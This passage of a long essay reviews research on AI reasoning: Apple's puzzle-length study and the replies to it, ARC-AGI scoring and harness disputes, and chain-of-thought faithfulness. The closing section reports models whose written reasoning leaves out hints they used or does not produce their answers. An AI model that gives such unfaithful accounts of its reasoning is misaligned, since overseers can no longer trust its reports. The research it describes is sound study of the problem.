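In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment on problem length, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 |
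| Checker jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Take *N* actors and their *N* agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks world | Rearrange *N* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

They compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, to versions that did not write out long reasoning first. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

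On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first generated more text before answering, but near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to generate less, although most were well below their output limits.

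Shojaee and colleagues found two other results more surprising. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) almost every time but failed at the river crossing with three pairs (11 moves), usually by the fourth move. They suggested that the models had seen few large river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. When the prompt included a solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping, the models did no better and still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

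The two algorithms behind the second result, which is often cited as the most damaging, were quite different. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is a complete recipe. It moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. The checkers algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model given it still has to search for the solution. The lack of improvement on checkers therefore shows little about whether the models could follow a recipe.

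### Replies to Apple

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a paper written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen's clearest point was that some of the puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross safely in a boat with three seats, yet Apple had counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, but noted that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

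Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, and with a four-person boat it reliably took 100 pairs across. It did worst with four or five pairs in a three-person boat. In a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one can row back for the next, so the 100-pair puzzle repeats a simple, safe pattern for almost 200 trips. The three-person puzzles are much shorter but require searching among moves that mostly lead to dead ends. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats length as only one of three influences on how well a model can learn a puzzle, along with the number of possible moves and how local each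 move's effect is.

Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the full solutions were too long to print, and quoted one that had broken off "to avoid making this too long". But at Lawsen's own estimate of about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need around 41,000 tokens, which fits within Apple's limit of 64,000, and most of the models failed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. Stopping early would make the list of moves incomplete, but it wouldn't produce an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

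Lawsen's last argument was that the models knew the method. When Lawsen asked several of them for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are very well known and probably in the training data, so a model could produce one from memory. They also cite Searle's Chinese Room to argue that someone can use a tool without understanding the problem. Their point about memory is a good one, so a better test would be to ask models for a program that solves a puzzle with newly invented rules.

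### How constant skill can look like collapse

The Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks needs 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes the puzzle with probability *p* raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Flawless run at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
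|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

If a model makes each move with 99.9% accuracy at every puzzle size, its score still falls from 77% to under 2% when the puzzle grows by four disks. Doubling the number of moves squares the chance of success, so the score seems to drop suddenly on a chart.

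Some of Apple's own numbers fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and collapsed at nine. A model with about 99.3% accuracy per move would solve 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles but only about 3% of nine-disk ones. At a 3% success rate, it would fail all of 25 attempts more than 40% of the time. An early first error doesn't show lost skill either, because a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong makes its first error at move 100 on average, however long the puzzle is.

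Shojaee and colleagues also reject the related explanation that random choices among tokens caused the errors. When they made R1 always pick the most probable token, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but a model can also make an error when the wrong token is the most probable one.

One of Apple's findings is harder to explain if the model's skill stayed constant. Claude made more than 100 moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. If its error rate had stayed at 1%, the average over 25 runs would typically vary by only about 20 moves. Something besides the length had changed. Perhaps the model put less work into a puzzle that looked too long. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach reports critics' similar argument that models give up on hundreds of tedious steps.

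People also get tired and make slips. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus treats the Apple results as further evidence that models can't reason reliably beyond their training data, but he concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Apple did not test people, so nobody knows how their accuracy would change as the puzzles got longer under the same conditions.

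### Telling a slip from a missing procedure

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by placing the model at each position along a correct solution and asking for only the next move. If errors are rare and evenly spread, and the product of the accuracies at each position predicts the score on the full puzzle, the model has a procedure and sometimes makes mistakes in following it. If it is nearly always wrong at certain positions, it lacks part of the procedure. If it does well at every position but much worse in a full run than the product predicts, the difficulty lies in carrying out a long sequence of moves.

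*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) measured how often several models chose a wrong move when they were given the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or checker jumping and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any position. Such errors would ruin a long run, but if they are independent, asking 11 times for each move and taking the majority answer reduces an 8% error rate to less than 0.01%.

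Checker jumping was different. Most moves were almost always right, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers on each side. GPT-5.2 did the same at 15. Voting can't fix these errors, because most of the votes are wrong. A skeptic could fairly call them gaps in the procedure. But different models failed at different positions, and they did better on the hardest moves when they had to plan eight moves ahead. By combining such plans, Pushkin and Abbé got o4-mini to solve puzzles with 13 checkers a side, while asking for one move at a time had failed beyond 11. Errors that go away when the model looks ahead seem more like misjudged positions than ignorance of the strategy.

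*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. The models received a list of words with a number for each, then were given words one at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without any written reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps more than half of its runs contained an error. Its accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation. The more errors they inserted, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Qwen3 reasoning models were unaffected by the inserted errors.

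Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each step is equally reliable, those figures correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then explain why GPT-5 could add up about 18 times as many words as Gemini.

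They conclude that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. This helps proponents who say that the models know what to do, but a model that knows the steps and can't carry them out still fails Tal Linzen's criterion of reliability.

The shape of the decline can't settle the dispute by itself. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) ran about 200,000 prompts on three reasoning models, using repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They found that a constant, independent error rate fits the results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens matter, add up until they produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of ways *q* in which the output can go wrong. When *q* is 2, the accuracy on a task of length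 *c* is 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>. The formula fits most of their tasks well, but it failed completely on one.

Suppose a model scores 90% at length 100. A constant error rate predicts 81% at length 200 and 66% at 400, but this formula predicts 44% and 13%. A model's accuracy could therefore fall much faster than a constant error rate predicts, even if the model is following a correct procedure with accumulating noise. A skeptic who argues from a steep decline has to rule out both kinds of error.

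### Newer models and earlier commitments

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike Apple, they stated a criterion, which is that accuracy should fall gradually as puzzles grow if models reason algorithmically, and abruptly if they match patterns. They found abrupt drops, often of more than 50%, and concluded that the models use brittle shortcuts. But they also explain that a constant error rate per move leads to "sharp collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi, so their criterion would classify a system that applied the right algorithm with 99.9% accuracy on each move as a pattern matcher.

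Results on other tests have changed quickly with newer models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest proof problems, while Gemini 3.1 stayed nearly perfect and GPT-5.2 declined only gently. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of the hard logic puzzles they were given in April 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of a sample of extremely hard sudokus and GPT-6 Astra solved 68%. Each solved 26% of a set of hard mazes. Output limits complicate these scores, since Claude ran out of tokens on 14 of the 50 sudokus.

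Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onward "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. He gave no data, and GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 are too old to test his claim. The sudoku and maze scores come from newer models, but those are different puzzles.

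Kambhampati made a different prediction in the same essay. He thinks Apple exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow, which depends on the model's training. He says newer models have pushed the limit further, but most of the time they probably haven't learned the algorithm.

Other participants made less specific commitments. Lawsen asked for puzzles with known solutions, a measure of difficulty other than length, and tests that distinguish knowing a method from printing its output. Lawsen did not say what result would count against reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues did not say what score would change their minds.

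Bubeck's claim and Kambhampati's are both too vague to test. Any model that makes occasional errors will fail if the puzzle is long enough, so Kambhampati can always find a length at which it fails, and Bubeck can always say that a failure at 20 disks isn't the old collapse. They could agree to measure a new model's accuracy on single moves first. At 99.99% accuracy, the model should complete the puzzle with 12 disks about two-thirds of the time. A completion rate near that would favor Bubeck, while a rate near zero would show that the model can't sustain the procedure over a long run. The two would have to agree beforehand whether accumulating noise would excuse such a failure.

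## The ARC puzzles and games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a collection of visual puzzles that people could solve fairly easily but AI systems of the time could hardly solve at all. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and explained in advance which ability he wanted it to measure. AI systems have since reached the pass mark on two versions of the test and, in one setup, on a third. Each time, Chollet and his colleagues announced or had already previewed a harder version.

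### A definition and a puzzle

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone doesn't count, because a developer can produce great skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems end up equally good at a game, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

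An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, each pair a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. People see colors, but models usually receive each color as a digit. The small puzzle below is invented and modeled on one that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute used.

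| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | green, gray, light blue (3 5 8) | gray (5) |
| Example 2 | orange, orange, red, orange, orange (7 7 2 7 7) | red (2) |
| Test | light blue, red, gray (8 2 5) | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "answer gray" or "take the second cell". The second example excludes both. "Take the middle cell" fits both examples and gives red for the test. But a solver that looks at the digits could also fit both examples with "take the least frequent digit, or the second smallest if several tie". That rule correctly gives 5 and 2 for the examples, but it gives 5, which is gray, for the test. The digits are arbitrary codes for colors, so renumbering the colors could change this solver's answer.

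### What Chollet said before and after o3

Chollet argued in 2019 that ARC could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but he also described it as a work in progress with known weaknesses. One weakness soon became clear when the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations, which most people would not call reasoning.

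Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had vastly increased model size and training data in between. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation and offered $600,000 for a program that solved more than 85% of a hidden set. According to ARC Prize (2024), the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest.

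On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. People average 64% on a somewhat easier set. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were private. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

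In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), François Chollet wrote that passing the test did not amount to reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that he did not think o3 had reached it. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The post also announced that a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, would appear in 2025, and that the main prize would stay open until someone produced an efficient, open-source program that scored 85%.

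Chollet, who had been skeptical of language models, changed his position on reasoning because of the test he built. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which lists him as benchmark designer, still describes models that answer without extended reasoning as limited to memorization and "interpolative retrieval", which is close to Subbarao Kambhampati's account. But it credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence and says that they "excel at reasoning". Its remaining objection is that their reasoning depends on how much they know about a field, which it says is not true of people.

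### Right grids from the wrong rules

ARC scores measure only whether the grids are correct, not which rules produced them. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models for both a grid and a rule in plain English. The team, which included Melanie Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same style, each built around a concept such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They compared the models' answers with ones that people had given in an earlier study.

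The team then sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. When four members classified 192 rules independently, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
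| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

For the puzzle about the middle cell, Claude gave almost exactly the rule about rare digits described above, and it happened to produce the right color. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by color code, and removing the first two. That rule fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

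A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, but the grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team examined. The comparison with people is less secure, partly because the data on people are incomplete. About 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be about 26%, close to o3's. People also saw colors while the models received digits, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would look for patterns in them.

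When the researchers showed the models images instead, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Counting correct grids therefore overstated these models' ability with text and understated it with images.

A proponent can reply that finding an intricate numerical pattern takes reasoning too. Beger and colleagues call such rules different from the ones people use, not incorrect. The rules matter most to someone who, like Mitchell, expects a reasoner's rule to work on new cases. Giving the solver more new cases tests that more directly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate of the open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but no model got all ten right on even 24% of the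 puzzles. A model with 63.5% accuracy that made its errors at random would get all ten right only about 1% of the time, so the best models evidently had the right rule for some puzzles. On many others they got only some of the grids right, which could mean that their rule didn't fit every grid or that they had the right rule and made slips. The study did not include the strongest commercial models.

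### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on lookalikes

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with about 30 for the originals. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the main prize. The winning programs are open source and run offline.

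By then ARC Prize had already explained why a high score on these puzzles might mean less than it once did. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the instructions did not mention ARC or specify which color each digit stood for. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is ARC's code. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It also described how a developer could train for the test without ever seeing the hidden puzzles. A model generates similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the hidden puzzles would be unfamiliar.

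Chollet's definition measures skill relative to experience. If a company doesn't disclose how many similar puzzles its model practiced on, outsiders can measure the model's skill but not its efficiency, which is a serious problem for the definition.

### Games with no rules and no goal

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. It made both hidden sets harder than the public one and different in kind.

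The designers also estimated how well a player without any understanding would do. They intended random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on easy opening levels. More systematic trial and error does better. In a 2025 preview contest, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The final games are different, but this result is a reason not to read much into low scores.

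The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the designers set the baseline at the median number of actions among the people who completed it, using the higher of the two middle numbers when an even number of people did.

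Suppose that this baseline is *h* actions and the system needs *a*. Its score for the level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²),

or zero if it doesn't finish. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. If a game has *n* levels and the system completes the first *k*, its score for the game is the smaller of two fractions:

- (1·*S*<sub>1</sub> + 2·*S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*·*S<sub>n</sub>*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
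- (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The total score is the average over all games. The technical report's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the games. However, the formula printed in the report would allow 132%, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring.

Here is an invented game with five levels, of which the system finishes four.

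| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (limit reached) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.26, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 28.4%. The other fraction is 10/15, or 66.7%, so the game score is the lower figure, 28.4%. Squaring heavily penalizes extra actions, so a system that finished every level of every game with twice the human number of actions would score only 25%.

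ARC Prize said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched or exceeded human efficiency, averaged over all the private games. It also advertised that people score 100%, which means that some people finished every game, not that a typical person would get a perfect score. OpenAI used ARC Prize's own gameplay logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From half a percent to 100

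At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize ends an attempt at a level after five times the median number of human actions, so any finished level scores at least 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that the model failed to finish at least seven-eighths of the levels, by weight, rather than finishing them slowly.

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | With the developer's memory settings |
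|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The last three rows come from Faisal's report on the December announcement, though GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score was already in the news on November 18 (TecStudio, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*). ARC Prize's separate competition for open-source programs ended with a top score of 72.56%, and its $700,000 main prize remains unclaimed.

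Some of the early failure seems to have come from trouble with large grids or with the test software, rather than from an inability to work out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games, replacing the grids with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games in March, cleared every level of all five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the rewritten games lost some of the spatial logic and the public games are easier to begin with.

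### What each harness lets a model remember

A harness is the software around a model during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model the current grid, receives an action, and determines what the model sees on the next turn.

ARC Prize told the model that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn. But a reply does not include the private reasoning that comes before it, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and any brief notes it had written beside them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 grids at most. In a longer game, the model could no longer see the opening moves, in which it had begun to learn the rules.

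On July 29, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had run GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting its beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize considers scores on the public games worthless as a measure of progress, because developers can prepare for those games. This problem doesn't invalidate OpenAI's comparison, because the same model played the same games both times.

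In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but at different levels of reasoning effort. At the same "high" level, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $41,000 for the Standard run.

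OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure, as EconoTimes (2026) notes. The Next Web's headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is misleading. According to ARC Prize, the adapter preserves the model's own earlier work and supplies no strategy for the games, so the model still has to solve them itself.

The Standard score is still useful because it is measured the same way for every company's model, and it puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Also, only the developer can see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check what the model carried from one turn to the next. Memory can be kept in the open, however, as Frieder (2026) shows in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder's system, built on an open model, writes confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses into ordinary files. It scored 75.56%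 on the competition's public leaderboard, although Frieder designed it specifically for ARC.

### Whether the harness was part of the commitment

Before any of these results, the *ARC-AGI-3* report said that the leaderboard "will not use a harness to report official scores". All models would get the same short instructions and no tools. ARC Prize wanted to exclude software that contained human ideas about how to play, and it had evidence that such software could produce misleading scores. With a harness built at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

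The promise was incomplete, because some software has to connect the model to the game and determine what the model remembers. The report specified the instructions and the limit on actions, but not whether the model's private reasoning would be kept from one turn to the next. Both sides can therefore cite the report. Identical treatment favors the Standard harness. But the report's stated aim was to test systems "served behind a general-purpose API", the interface through which outside software uses a model, without special preparation for ARC, and OpenAI's memory settings are general features of its interface. The report also predicted that good ideas from harnesses would move behind that interface and become part of the models.

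OpenAI objected only after a low score, but its objection doesn't depend on the score. A harness that discards a player's plans would handicap any system that makes plans. It also makes the comparison with people unfair, since the human players remembered what they had been thinking. The adapter score therefore better measures what the model can do, while the Standard score is more useful for comparing companies. ARC Prize was right to publish both, but it would have avoided the dispute by specifying the model's memory in March.

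The harness doesn't show whether Astra had been trained on similar games. ARC Prize had promised to discount gains from training aimed at the test "to the extent possible", but it can't do this very well if the developer keeps its training data secret. The hidden games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so such training should help less than it did with the grid puzzles, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

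ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as compact logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Gary Marcus accepted the result the day it appeared. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for years that AI needs such symbolic models of the world. He added that success on ARC does not prove AGI and that the key question is how robust the ability is, but he did not name a test of robustness or a score that would satisfy him.

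### A moving target, announced in advance

ARC has had four versions in eight years, but their dates are mostly evidence against the suspicion that no result would satisfy Chollet. He announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same post as o3's success, so that announcement alone can't show that he had planned the new version regardless. But ARC Prize released preview games for ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, months before the ARC-AGI-2 contest ended with a best score of 24%, so nobody can accuse it of inventing the third test to avoid conceding a pass on the second. The technical report also acknowledges that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target".

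More importantly, ARC Prize stood by its concessions. Chollet said that o3 had a new ability to adapt, and his foundation repeated this in later reports. ARC Prize wrote that Astra had surpassed the human baseline and paid out the prize for ARC-AGI-2. Its doubts about the older puzzles rest on evidence of ARC material in training data, which would be a flaw whether or not models had passed.

The policy is less satisfactory as a test of AGI, because passing any single version can't confirm that a system has general intelligence. Chollet's criterion of December 2024 would be met only when nobody could devise another task that is easy for people and hard for AI, and a determined designer can always keep looking. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Proponents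 can still cite the concessions ARC Prize has already made to argue that models reason.

ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require inventing new ideas, not just using known ones. Chollet's criterion requires tasks that ordinary people find easy, so the new test will meet it only if untrained members of the public can solve the tasks, as they solved the old ones. If only inventive people can, machines will be held to a higher standard than the one Chollet set in 2024.

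## Whether the written reasoning steps produce the answer

ARC scores, like most of the results discussed so far, depend only on a model's answers or moves. Reasoning models also write pages of working, and some proponents treat this working as evidence in itself, as Sébastien Bubeck did with the unit distance proof.

A chain of thought can have three properties that people often confuse. It is valid if each step follows from the previous ones, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. The third property is that the answer depends on it, meaning that changing the text would change the answer. A model that had already computed its answer could still write out a textbook proof that was valid, even though the proof wasn't faithful and the answer didn't depend on it. A model's answer can also depend on a row of dots written in place of reasoning steps, although the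 dots can't be valid.

### Checking every step of a maze search

Reasoning steps written in ordinary language are hard to check for validity, and DeepSeek-R1 can write pages of them about a small problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025) used mazes instead, because a program can check every step. The team trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 examples. Each example contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, the record of a search through it, and a correct path. The search used A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the cell with the lowest sum of moves from the start and estimated moves to the goal.

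On new mazes of the type used in training, the model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a completely valid search record. Valmeekam and colleagues then tested a similar model on searches longer than any in its training. In the longest group, it found a correct path only 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came with a valid record. They conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism.

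As with the Tower of Hanoi, rare slips could explain the decline. Records of that length contain roughly 800 or more operations. If errors were independent, a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would write a fully valid record less than half the time.

Their experiment with reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss. They rewarded models only for correct paths, much as developers reward reasoning models only for correct answers. In a model trained on grids with randomly placed walls, correct paths rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on ordinary mazes, that share stayed near 98%. Rewarding only answers can therefore make the written steps less valid, but doesn't always.

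Larger models also write out reasoning that doesn't lead to their answers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces in which models counted wrongly. In 434 of them, the final number could not be derived from the text of the trace. Of 80 correct answers on lists longer than the models could usually count, 30 had traces with no actual counting.

### Hints that go unmentioned

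Experimenters can test faithfulness by adding something to a question that may influence the answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, according to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A. When a hint appeared to have influenced the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

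In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on how mentions are identified, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Low faithfulness is therefore not common to all reasoning models, though even the best of these left out about one hint in ten.

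People misreport their reasons too. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper on this by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and add that people's explanations after the fact may reveal little about how they reached a conclusion. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason, so a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't show that it can't reason. But the comparison also weakens Bubeck's argument, because if a person's account of their own thinking is poor evidence of how they thought, a model's account needs independent support as well.

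When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, that doesn't show that its written steps had no effect on the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint subtly biases the steps and that this bias builds up along the chain. Every step could then contribute to the answer, even though none mentions the hint. Hinted questions are also unusually easy to answer without any steps, because the model can copy the hint.

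### Records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues also shuffled the search records in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the record of a search through a different maze. They compared models trained on the shuffled records with models trained on the unshuffled ones, using mazes of the type used in training and cave-like grids that neither group of models had trained on.

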